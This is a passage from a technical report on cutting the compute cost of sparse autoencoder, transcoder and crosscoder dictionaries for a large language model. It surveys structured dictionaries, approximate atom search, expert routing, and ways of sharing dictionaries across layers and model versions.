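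This floor is low compared with pretraining. A forward pass takes a third as much compute per token as a training step, so if the dictionaries are trained on T tokens and the model is pretrained on P, the floor is T/(3P) of the pretraining compute. The floor is 0.016% for the million-atom suite, 0.04% for the 16-million-atom suite and 0.6% for the billion-atom suite. Running the model would therefore not by itself push any of the three above 1% of pretraining compute.

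The floor is higher in GPU-hours because Goodfire's recording ran at only about 11% of an H100's peak speed. At that rate, producing activations for the million-atom suite would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, while training the dictionaries with sparse kernels would take about 11,000. For a suite with 131,072 atoms per layer, recording would take most of the GPU time, so running the model faster would save more time than using an encoder that needs less compute.

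## Structured dictionaries and approximate search

With sparse kernels, almost all the remaining arithmetic in SAE training is comparing every activation with every atom, which takes 2dm FLOPs per token. Classical algorithms have the same problem. In DB-KSVD, a version of K-SVD for language models, Valentin and colleagues found that precomputing inner products takes most of the compute in sparse coding, and that the search steps for each sample add little. At one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comparing one activation with every atom in a dictionary of 1,048,576 takes 15 billion FLOPs.

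Signal processing researchers avoided this computation either by building the dictionary from smaller parts, so that many atoms share calculations, or by searching for the best atoms without scoring all of them.

### Dictionaries built from smaller parts

Wavelets and other fixed dictionaries come with fast algorithms that compute all the inner products together, but nobody can adapt them to new data. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, combined the two approaches by writing the dictionary as

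D = ΦA,

where Φ is a fixed base dictionary with a fast algorithm, and each column of A has at most p nonzero entries. Every atom is then a mix of at most p base atoms. The scores of all atoms are Aᵀ(Φᵀy), so a program compares the signal y with the base atoms once and then combines p of the results for each atom. The second step takes 2pm FLOPs instead of 2dm.

The idea of double sparsity came from a dictionary K-SVD had learned from 100,000 image patches. Its atoms looked regular even though the algorithm didn't require them to be, which suggested they could be described more simply. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that double sparsity reduces overfitting and needs fewer training examples. With a base of 7,168 atoms and p = 64, scoring a million atoms for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 240 million FLOPs, 63 times fewer than the full comparison.

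The difficulty is finding a good base for language model activations. Decades of work on images had produced good candidates, such as wavelets, but activations have no equivalent. Rubinstein and colleagues found that training an ordinary dictionary first and then approximating its atoms performs badly, because the atoms may not have a sparse form in the chosen base.

*Separable Dictionary Learning* (Hawe, Seibert and Kleinsteuber, 2013) uses the grid structure of images. The method learns a small dictionary A for the columns and another, B, for the rows. Each atom of the full dictionary is the Kronecker product of one pattern from A and one from B. For 8 × 8 patches, two small dictionaries of 16 patterns each give 256 atoms but contain 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary dictionary of that size. If S is the patch written as a grid, the scores are AᵀSB, and computing them takes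 6,144 FLOPs instead of 32,768.

This structure let Hawe and colleagues learn from whole 64 × 64 images of faces and fill in large missing regions. Rusu and Irofti later reached competitive results with less computation in *Efficient and Parallel Separable Dictionary Learning* (2020). Such dictionaries may also need less data. According to *Robust Kronecker Component Analysis* (2018), the number of samples required grows with the combined size of the small dictionaries rather than the size of the full one.

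Arranging DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 7,168 coordinates in a 64 × 112 grid and using 1,024 patterns for each side would give a million atoms and reduce the computation needed for scoring by a factor of about 100. But whereas neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar, the order of an activation's coordinates is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect its features to follow the grid's rows and columns. The whole dictionary would also have only 180,000 adjustable numbers, fewer than one for every five atoms.

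The atoms of a Kronecker dictionary must also overlap more than those of the best unstructured dictionary of the same size. Hawe and colleagues proved that a Kronecker dictionary's coherence, the largest overlap between any two of its atoms, equals the larger coherence of its two parts. One part would have to fit 1,024 patterns into 64 dimensions, so by the Welch bound its coherence, and therefore the whole dictionary's, would be at least 0.12. The classical guarantee for sparse coding would then hold for at most four active atoms, compared with 42 for the best unstructured dictionary.

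Le Magoarou and Gribonval (2015), in *Flexible Multi-layer Sparse Approximations of Matrices and Applications*, approximated a matrix as a product of several sparse ones, which is how fast transforms work. For example, the Hadamard transform of 1,024 numbers uses a matrix of more than a million entries, all 1 or −1. Ten sparse factors with two nonzero entries per row, or 20,480 in total, give the same result. This reduction of about 51-fold is possible only because the matrix is so regular, and a trained encoder may not have a close approximation of this kind.

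In 2010 Jenatton and colleagues instead arranged the atoms in a tree and allowed an atom to be active only if its parent was also active. Their solver still took gradient steps that involved every atom, but a solver could use this rule to skip all the descendants of an inactive atom. The tree requires every specific concept to have one general parent that is active whenever the concept is, but a village name, for example, might fit equally well under places and under proper names.

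### Searching without scoring every atom

Jost, Vandergheynst and Frossard published tree-based pursuit in 2006. It groups similar atoms, gives each group a representative, then groups the representatives the same way until they form a tree. At each step of matching pursuit, the search starts at the top and follows the branch whose representative has the largest inner product with the residual. With two branches at each level, finding one of a million atoms takes about 40 comparisons.

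The search can miss the best atom. Suppose a₁ = (1, 0) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8) from the toy dictionary form one group, and a₂ = (0, 1) is alone in another. For the point (2, 5), the best atom is a₃, with a score of 5.2. But the representative halfway between a₁ and a₃ scores 4.0, so the search returns a₂, which scores 5.0.

Locality-sensitive hashing doesn't need a tree. *TENNOR* (2026) explains that it uses random functions that tend to put similar items in the same bucket, so looking in one bucket gives a short list of candidates. For atoms of length one, the nearest atom also has the largest inner product, so the method applies directly. According to *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025), a typical algorithm searches N items in time proportional to N^ρ and needs memory proportional to N^(1+ρ). The exponent ρ can be as low as 1/c², where c is the distance to the items the search should ignore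 divided by the distance to the items it should find.

For sparse codes, c is close to 1. If an activation is an equal mix of 32 atoms at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.18. After rescaling to length one, the activation is 1.28 away from each active atom and 1.41 away from an unrelated one, so c is 1.10 and ρ is 0.82. Ignoring constant factors, a search through a million atoms would take about 90,000 steps, 12 times fewer than comparing the activation with every atom. The hash tables would have about 95 billion entries, 13 times as many as the encoder has weights. Newer hash functions have lower exponents in theory, but the activation would still not be close to any single atom. The encoder also changes during training, so the program would have to rebuild the tables repeatedly.

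Safe screening rules never discard an active atom. El Ghaoui and colleagues published the first for the L1 penalty in 2010. If λ is the strength of the penalty and λₘ is the largest inner product between the signal y and any atom, ignoring signs, an atom must be inactive when

|inner product with y| < λ − ‖y‖(1 − λ/λₘ).

For the point (3, 4) and the toy dictionary, ‖y‖ and λₘ are both 5, so the right-hand side is 2λ − 5. When λ = 4.6, the right-hand side is 4.2, so the rule discards a₁ and a₂, whose inner products are 3 and 4. When λ = 0.5, it is negative, so the rule discards nothing.

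The rule saves time in iterative methods such as FISTA, which can leave the discarded atoms out of later iterations. It cannot reduce the computation in an SAE's encoder, because applying the rule requires the inner product of every atom with the signal, which is all the encoder computes. Testing whole groups of atoms would avoid computing every inner product, since an atom's inner product with the signal y can differ from that of its group's centre by at most ‖y‖ times the distance between the atom and the centre. But to rule out inner products as low as 0.18 for an activation of length one, every atom in a group would have to be within about 10 degrees of the centre, so the group would consist of near-duplicates.

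In 2016 Mensch and colleagues modified the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues to read only a random subset of the numbers in each signal and update only the matching rows of the dictionary. Their version was about ten times faster on two terabytes of brain scans. Each scan had around 200,000 values, many of them redundant because neighbouring points in the brain behave alike. The dictionary had fewer than a hundred atoms, whereas an SAE has far more atoms than dimensions.

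Sampling could still work as a first pass for an SAE. A program could score all million atoms on a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's coordinates, then compute exact scores for the most promising ones. If the atoms point in random directions, the approximate scores have an error of about 0.035. To find 98% of the active atoms in the equal mix of 32, the program would need exact scores for only about 2,400 candidates, which would cut the computation for encoding almost tenfold. For atoms with half that weight, it would need exact scores for about a third of the dictionary. Real atoms overlap more than random ones, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

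### Routing each token to one small dictionary

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed a solution from language models. A Switch SAE divides its atoms among N small SAEs, called experts. For each activation, a router computes a probability for each expert, using a matrix with one row per expert, and only the most probable expert runs. Multiplying that expert's output by its probability lets training adjust the router too. A second training objective promotes equal use of the experts.

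Without sparse kernels, training a Switch SAE takes 12dm/N + 6dN FLOPs per token, where the second term is for the router. Mudide and colleagues trained dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, using 820 million tokens. With 32 active atoms, Switch SAEs could often reach the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute.

Switch SAEs needed more atoms to do so. At a fixed width of 24,576 atoms, Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts had higher error than TopK SAEs, though they mostly did better than older ReLU SAEs. Mudide and colleagues describe the compute saving at this width as up to 128-fold. Their formula gives 96-fold for 128 experts when the router is included, because each expert has only 192 atoms and the router is a third as large as one expert.

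How much quality a Switch SAE loses relative to a TopK SAE also depends on where in the model it is trained. With eight experts and 65,536 atoms on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variance and the TopK SAE 96.1%. On the MLP output of GPT-2's layer 8, the figures were 73.3% and 78.2%. A project like Gemma Scope would therefore lose more quality from using Switch SAEs at its attention and MLP sites than on the residual stream.

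Duplication explains part of the loss. An activation usually combines many features, but only one expert processes it, so several experts have to learn the same common features. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of atoms had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in the TopK SAEs. Ten percent more atoms would make up for exact copies, but the average similarity between neighbouring atoms also rose, so the true loss of capacity is probably larger. Mudide and colleagues found that the gap in error narrowed as dictionaries grew, and they expect it to matter less at large scale, although the largest dictionaries they compared had far fewer than a million atoms.

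In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce duplication by sending each activation to several experts and keeping the k highest scores across those experts. They also made the atoms within an expert less alike by amplifying the difference between each encoder row and the expert's average row. Their Scale SAE had 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier expert designs. Most of the benefit came from using two experts instead of one.

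Their results for Switch SAEs are less favorable than those of Mudide and colleagues. With the same compute per token, a Switch SAE with 24,576 atoms did not beat a TopK SAE with only 768. Each expert in this test had 768 atoms, whereas Mudide and colleagues gave each expert 24,576 in their equal-compute comparison. The Scale SAE beat the 768-atom TopK SAE on reconstruction error by about 40% at 32 to 128 active atoms, but this is an easy baseline because a dictionary with 768 atoms in 768 dimensions is not overcomplete. GPT-2 predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions, even though the Scale SAE was 32 times as wide.

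The savings from routing and sparse kernels also do not fully combine. Dividing a million atoms among 128 experts gives each expert 8,192, or 256 per active atom when k is 32. Draye and colleagues found that sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding only with at least 650 atoms per active atom. Each expert would therefore use dense matrix products, and the saving over a TopK SAE with sparse kernels would be about 21-fold, not 128-fold.

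### Encoders that share work between atoms

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* applies a Kronecker structure to the encoder but leaves the dictionary unconstrained, which avoids the main restriction of separable dictionaries. The design, KronSAE, divides the atoms into groups called heads. A head with four "base" scores and four "extension" scores has 16 atoms, one for each pair. An atom's score is the square root of the product of its base and extension scores if both are positive, and zero otherwise. The encoder therefore computes eight inner products for 16 atoms.

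In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, KronSAE reduced encoder FLOPs by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than one percentage point. Its atoms were also easier to describe and less prone to absorption than those of TopK SAEs. The underlying scores often had mixed meanings. One base score responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas, and the extension scores separated these meanings. The widest dictionaries tested had 65,536 atoms. If the same saving applied to the 16-million-atom suite for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would reduce the suite's compute from 6% of pretraining compute to just under 4%.

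Larger heads would save more computation. With 1,024 heads of 32 base and 32 extension scores, a million atoms would need 65,536 inner products, 16 times fewer. But atoms in the same head are not independent. If base 1 with extension 1 and base 2 with extension 2 both have high scores, then either base 1 with extension 2 or base 2 with extension 1 must score at least as high as the weaker of the first two atoms, because the two pairs of scores have the same product. Small heads limit these false activations but save less computation.

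Product keys, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019 for memory layers in language models, take the idea furthest. Each encoder row combines two halves, each from its own list of 1,024, which gives about a million combinations. An atom's score is the sum of its two half-scores. The k best atoms can only use halves that are among the k best in their own list, so with k = 32 the search only has to check 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The search is exact, and computing the half-scores takes a thousandth of the FLOPs of a full encoder. But false activations are also most severe with product keys, because all the atoms effectively belong to one head.

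*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the hierarchical SAE closest to the tree-structured dictionaries of 2010. It is an ordinary TopK SAE in which each atom has its own small SAE of 16 or 64 child atoms. Each small SAE runs only if its parent atom is active, and keeps only the best child. One parent responded to airports in general, and its children to American airports, airport size and the word "airport" itself.

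The children need little compute because they operate in a space of only four or eight dimensions. With 16,384 parents, 64 children each and 32 active parents, adding the hierarchy to a Gemma-2-2B encoder would increase the compute for a forward pass by about 3% and give the dictionary over a million child atoms. Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 children per parent, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that used four times the compute. Since the parents account for nearly all the compute, adding the children improved reconstruction about as much as making a flat dictionary four times as wide. A child atom therefore helps reconstruction much less than an ordinary atom, but it also uses far less compute.

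With the hierarchy, absorption increased more slowly with width than in the standard SAEs, and the same sentence in different languages activated more similar sets of atoms. Training with the hierarchy took slightly less time than training a standard SAE with the usual extra objective for dead atoms.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, also encourage a hierarchy but do not reduce the encoder's compute. They train nested dictionaries at the same time. In one arrangement of 16,384 atoms, the first 512 have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 1,024, the first 2,048 and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors. The early atoms have to stay general because the smallest dictionary has to work without the later ones, and this generality reduces absorption.

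Muchane and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs change only the training objective and leave the atoms in a flat set. A specific atom can be active when no general one is, so the program still has to score every atom. Matryoshka SAEs could save compute only indirectly, if their atoms were so much more useful that a narrower dictionary was enough.

### A two-stage search through a million atoms

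Suppose a team divides 1,048,576 atoms into 1,024 groups of 1,024 and gives each group a representative. For each activation, the encoder first scores the 1,024 representatives, then scores all the atoms in the best eight groups. That takes 1,024 + 8 × 1,024 = 9,216 comparisons, about 114 times fewer than scoring every atom.

The saving grows with the width of the dictionary. The next table assumes that the number of groups equals the number of atoms in each group, that the encoder always searches eight groups, and that sparse kernels handle the rest of the training step. The last two columns give the compute for all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including running the model to produce activations, relative to the compute used to pretrain it.

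| Atoms per layer | Comparisons per token | Reduction | Compute with a full encoder | Compute with two-stage search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9,216 | 114 times | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 16 million | 36,864 | 455 times | 6% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 294,912 | 3,600 times | 58 times | 2.2% |

In theory, two-stage search reduces the compute needed for a billion atoms per layer to about 2% of pretraining compute. Product keys would reduce the number of comparisons even further, about 33,000-fold at that width, but they build every encoder row from shared halves, while two-stage search lets each atom keep its own row. The savings from two-stage search are only useful if recall, the share of the best atoms that the search finds, stays high.

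High recall requires the active atoms to be concentrated in a few groups. If 32 atoms are active and the groups are random, nearly every active atom is in a different group, so even the best eight groups contain only about a quarter of them. The groups should therefore contain atoms that are often active together.

Each representative also has to score highly whenever any atom in its group is active, which is easiest if the atoms point in similar directions. In the equal mix of 32 atoms, suppose every atom has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its group's representative. One active atom then raises the representative's score by about 0.09, while the other active atoms typically change it by about 0.01 if they point in random directions, so the search would easily find the right groups. If the representative is instead the average of 1,024 unrelated atoms, one active atom raises its score by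 less than 0.006, which would be too small to distinguish from the random changes.

These two requirements conflict. Atoms that point in similar directions are rarely active together in a good sparse code, because one of them can usually replace both. Each group of similar atoms may therefore contribute only one active atom, in which case the encoder would have to search about 32 groups instead of eight. That would reduce the saving for a million atoms from 114-fold to 31-fold, which is still large.

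Nobody can assign atoms to groups in advance, so groups have to form during training. An atom in a group that the search skips gets no gradient, even if it would have fitted the activation well. A poor early assignment can therefore last, and the atom may die. Switch SAEs counter this by balancing the use of experts, but this conflicts with the large differences in how often concepts occur. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) instead learns parent-child pairs within a single set of atoms. The atoms in a pair must be linked in reconstruction as well as in when they are active. The method found many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs. A team could use such pairs to build groups, but the method is designed to find hierarchies, not to save compute.

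### Why GPUs may save less time than arithmetic

*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) compared an ordinary two-matrix layer with one that skips inactive entries in the second matrix, testing both on single inputs. Small layers became slower. In the largest layers, multiplication by the second matrix was up to 7.1 times faster on a GPU, but the whole layer was only 1.28 to 1.78 times faster because the first matrix was still dense and selecting the largest entries took time.

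Two-stage search reduces the encoder's arithmetic, but memory reads limit the speedup in training. Different tokens need different groups of atoms, so a batch of 4,096 tokens uses nearly all 1,024 groups. The GPU then has to read the whole encoder, which is about 15 gigabytes for a million atoms on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This takes an H100 about 4.5 milliseconds, while comparing every token with every atom takes 62 milliseconds at peak speed. Two-stage search could therefore make the encoder at most 14 times faster, even if it removed nearly all the arithmetic.

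A batch of 131,072 tokens, the size that OpenAI used, would solve this, since the GPU would use each group for about a thousand tokens every time it loaded it. The full comparison would take about 2 seconds per batch and the search about 18 milliseconds. With either method, Adam takes another 126 milliseconds to update all the weights. That is small compared with 2 seconds, but it would reduce the training speedup from 114 times to about 15. Skipping updates to atoms that no token in the batch activated would save time only on rarer atoms, because the average atom is active four times per batch.

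Splitting the groups among many GPUs would spread the memory and the updates. Mudide and colleagues expect expert designs to work best in large clusters, with each expert on its own GPU. The GPUs would then have to send each activation to wherever its groups are stored, and a GPU with heavily used groups would slow down the others. Mudide and colleagues counted FLOPs and did not report training times, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in computation would remain in a large run.

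## Sharing work across layers and model versions

Even with an encoder that uses less compute, covering DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 61 dictionaries, and the next release would need a new set. Many of the atoms would be near-copies of each other. When McDougall and colleagues merged dictionaries from different layers of Gemma 3, they kept selecting atoms from different layers that represented more or less the same concept. Sharing atoms, or at least training runs, between layers and model versions could avoid learning the same concept many times.

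### How signal processing shared work

Researchers in signal processing often had to decompose several related signals, such as recordings of one event from different sensors. In 2006 Tropp and colleagues published a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that chooses one set of atoms for all the signals but gives each signal its own weights. At each step, the algorithm adds up the magnitudes of each atom's inner products with all the residuals and picks the atom with the largest total.

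With the toy dictionary and k = 1, the points (3, 4) and (3, 1) give totals of 6, 5 and 7.6 for a₁, a₂ and a₃, so both points are assigned a₃. Coded on its own, (3, 1) would have been assigned a₁, so sharing raises its squared error from 1 to 3.24. The method works well only when the signals have atoms in common.

Coupled dictionaries have separate atoms but share a code. In 2010 Yang and colleagues trained one dictionary on blurred image patches and another on sharp versions of the same patches, so that the same code reconstructed both versions of a patch. To sharpen a new blurred patch, they found its code with the first dictionary and used the second to reconstruct a sharp version from that code.

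A simpler way to share work is a warm start, which begins an optimization from the solution to a similar problem. Solvers for L1-penalized problems often start with a large λ and lower it in steps, using each code as the starting point for the next.

### One dictionary for every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Each layer's activation was a separate training example, so one token in a 12-layer model gives 12 examples. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models.

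Sharing one dictionary across layers reduces the number of weights but not the training compute. A single dictionary with a million atoms for all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have 15 billion weights, compared with 0.9 trillion for 61 separate ones. But a dictionary that trains on T tokens from L layers still processes L × T activations, which Lawson and colleagues note takes about as much compute as training L separate SAEs.

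Lawson and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with separate SAEs of the same width on three Pythia models and found that it reconstructed activations about as well. It left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained on five Pythia models, but 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma result was worse despite two and a half times as much training, so the good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

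Lawson and colleagues had expected an atom to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward. To test this, they measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over the layers. Across 10 million tokens, the variance of the layer at which an atom was active was 54 to 88% of the variance for all atoms together, so a typical atom was active at many different layers. For a single token, though, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of that atom's overall variance. In a 12-layer model with evenly spread activity, values near the middle of these ranges would mean a standard deviation of about three layers over all tokens, but well under one layer for a single token.

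The same atom is useful at many layers, but usually at only one or two for a given token. The shared dictionary also had few pairs of atoms that pointed in similar directions, which suggests that it had not stored a separate copy of each atom for every layer. In larger Pythia models, activations at neighbouring layers were more alike and atoms were active over a wider range of layers, and both trends favor sharing a dictionary across layers in a frontier model.

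### One dictionary for each group of similar layers

A shared dictionary saves compute only if it trains on fewer activations from each layer. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) grouped similar layers and trained one SAE per group. Each SAE trained on a billion tokens, with each token's activation taken from a randomly chosen layer in the group. If running the model takes A FLOPs and training one SAE takes S, sorting L layers into G groups reduces the total from A + LS to A + GS.

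They measured the average angle between the activations at each pair of layers and repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. They then used the smallest number of groups that kept the average of each group's largest angular distance below 0.2. Quality fell faster once that average exceeded 0.2.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Unexplained variance with groups | Unexplained variance with narrower SAEs on every layer |
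|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because those SAEs used the same compute as the groups. Grouping was better on all three models, but only by 3 to 6%. A full set of SAEs took about twice the compute and left about 0.015 less of the variance unexplained than the groups did. Replacing activations with reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by about 6% with groups, and by about 0.6 percentage points less with the full set. Language models could describe the atoms about equally well in both cases. A single SAE for all layers did worst, which shows that Lawson and colleagues' shared dictionary needed its extra training examples.

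For wide dictionaries, running the model takes little of the total compute, so the saving depends almost entirely on the number of groups. With the same ratios of groups to layers as in the Pythia models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 23 to 31 dictionaries instead of 61. With sparse kernels, its suite of 16-million-atom dictionaries would then take 2.3 to 3% of the pretraining compute instead of 6%.

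The Pythia experiments may make grouping look better than it would with larger dictionaries, because they had far more data than their small dictionaries needed. They used a billion tokens, or at least 30,000 activations per atom, whereas the SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues stopped improving at 1,200 to 2,400. The 16-million-atom suite would have only about 2,400 tokens per atom, so splitting those tokens between layers could do more harm. Atoms shared across layers would still be trained on data from the whole group, but an atom that matters at only one layer would get a half or a third as many examples.

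Grouping layers also depends on the residual stream carrying its content forward. Each layer's attention and MLP outputs contain what that layer adds, so dictionaries for these outputs probably have less in common across layers. Ghilardi and colleagues tested grouping only on the residual stream.

### Starting from a neighbouring layer

A team that wants a separate dictionary for each layer can still use a warm start. Ghilardi and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an SAE trained on one layer transfers to both earlier and later layers. Reconstruction got worse as the layers got farther apart, and the decline followed the angle between their activations. It would therefore be sensible to train dictionaries from scratch at a few layers spaced through the model, and use each as the starting point for the dictionaries of nearby layers.

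*ReSAE* (2026) removes what two layers have in common before training. It fits a linear map that predicts the activation at one selected layer from the activation at the previous selected layer, then trains the SAE only on the part the map fails to predict. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applying such a map would take 2d² FLOPs per token, about 0.1% of the compute for training a million-atom dictionary. The dictionary might need fewer atoms because it would not have to relearn concepts that earlier layers pass on unchanged. But *ReSAE* was designed to let researchers alter several layers at once without the errors building up, and its dictionaries describe only what is new at a layer.

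### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic, is a modern form of coupled dictionary. It computes one sparse code from the activations at several layers and uses that code to reconstruct all of them. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes the standard design, which has a separate encoder E and dictionary D for every layer. In the notation used here, with yₗ as the activation at layer l:

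z = TopK(E₁y₁ + E₂y₂ + … + E_L y_L + c)

ŷₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

Here c and bₗ are learned offsets. Each atom now has L directions, one per layer, so it can represent a concept whose direction changes between layers.

A crosscoder with m atoms performs the usual matrix products at every layer, so without sparse kernels it takes 12Lmd FLOPs per token. L separate SAEs with m atoms each take the same compute, but they have Lm atoms in total. A crosscoder with Lm atoms would take L times as much, or 12L²md FLOPs per token. The crosscoder matches the compute of the separate SAEs only if m atoms are enough for the whole model, as they would be if every concept were present at every layer.

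According to *fmxcoders*, the atoms of standard crosscoders appear evenly spread over the layers when judged by the size of their directions, but on average only one or two layers determine whether an atom is active. This agrees with what Lawson and colleagues found for single tokens. If this pattern holds in larger models, most of the encoder and dictionary weights in a crosscoder contribute little.

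### Cross-layer transcoders and their quadratic cost

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each atom reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* used a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model, so that researchers could trace how a prompt leads, through the atoms, to the next token.

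An atom at the first layer needs L output directions and an atom at the last layer needs one, so the average is (L + 1)/2. Each atom still has only one encoder row. Compared with ordinary transcoders that have the same number of atoms per layer, both the number of weights and the compute without sparse kernels grow by a factor of

(L + 3)/4.

That is about 7 for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, and 16 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More layers therefore mean both more atoms and more layers for each atom to write to.

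McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to bring the compute back to roughly linear growth, splitting the atoms at each layer among many chips. Each chip picked its own most active atoms, added up their output directions, and sent only the sums to be combined. Atoms on different chips therefore never compete for a place in the code, which may let in some redundant ones. The team also used an approximate search for the top scores, and found that returning 75 to 97.5% of the correct atoms worked well. Because these kernels relied on BatchTopK, the team had to wait until after training to convert the dictionaries to its usual JumpReLU thresholds.

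Memory remains a problem. A cross-layer transcoder for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a million atoms per layer would have 15 trillion weights. Training it in 32-bit precision would take at least 235 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 2,900 H100s. Even at six bytes per weight, training would need 1,100 H100s.

The kernels would also save less time than their theoretical 96-fold reduction in arithmetic suggests. At the sparse decoding speeds that Draye and colleagues measured, fetching all the output directions would take about twice as long as the encoder pass. The kernels would then reduce the time about 32-fold, and a training step would take nearly three times as long as for 61 ordinary transcoders. That estimate leaves out the weight updates, which would take even longer than the encoder pass unless batches were very large.

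DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. For all five Gemma 3 models, it trained crosscoders on just four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. Each crosscoder atom reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones.

McDougall and colleagues warm-started both kinds of model from single-layer dictionaries. Joining the dictionaries brought in the near-copies mentioned earlier, so they went through the layers in order, and each time they kept an atom, they removed the most similar atoms in later layers. Training then began with many active atoms per token and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. They report that the warm start shortened training, because single-layer dictionaries are easier to train in parallel, but they do not say by how much. At the end of training, a crosscoder's atoms still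 pointed in directions fairly similar to their starting ones, so the single-layer dictionaries already contained much of what the crosscoder learned.

Cross-layer transcoders are worth some extra compute because they give simpler explanations. In McDougall and colleagues' tests, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer atoms than ordinary ones to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* warns that this simplicity can be misleading. In a toy model whose mechanism was known, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. It predicted the right outputs but hid how the model reached them, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this substitution. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A laboratory that wants to cover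 every layer would therefore do better to start with ordinary transcoders, which take less compute and cannot skip layers.

### From a base model to its chat version

After pretraining, developers train the resulting base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This stage is much shorter than pretraining, so the base model's dictionaries may still fit the further-trained model.

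SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly work on its chat version too. Lieberum and colleagues applied them to the chat model's own responses. Replacing activations with the reconstructions raised the prediction loss only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model, though the reconstruction error itself looked worse. Their explanation is that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base-model SAE added 0.863 to the loss of Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of its chat version. That test used ordinary web text, where the two versions should differ least.

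Average loss can hide changes in the behavior that safety researchers care about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took Gemma Scope dictionaries for five layers and trained them further on chat data. The loss barely changed, but the dictionaries reconstructed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests much better. The cosine similarity between that direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98, which means the missing share of the direction's squared length fell from about a quarter to 4%.

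A short period of further training therefore seems worthwhile, and DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the corresponding base dictionary and trained it on the chat model's responses to real user prompts. They found this converged faster than training from scratch. It also keeps most atoms in place, so researchers can compare the two versions atom by atom.

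### From one release to the next

It is less clear how long a dictionary remains useful as a model keeps changing. Pruning, which sets a chosen share of a model's weights to zero, offers some evidence. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied DeepMind's dictionaries, without retraining them, to pruned models. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda, a more careful method, also uses how strongly each weight's inputs are active.

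| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 1B | half the weights, Wanda | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 1B | half the weights, by magnitude | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% of the weights, Wanda | 0.283 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% of the weights, by magnitude | 0.369 |

The dictionaries still worked after large changes to the weights when the pruning was careful. But unlike pruning, which only removes parts of a model, further training can teach the model new concepts for which the old dictionary has no atoms.

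Crosscoders can help identify what has changed between model versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained them on snapshots of a model from different points in pretraining, to follow features as they appeared and developed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did similar work on a single A100, with 16,384 atoms and about 400 million tokens per crosscoder. A laboratory could use a small comparison like this to decide which layers need new dictionaries. It might still struggle to interpret what is new, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that atoms specific to one of two models tend to be active too often and to mix several meanings.

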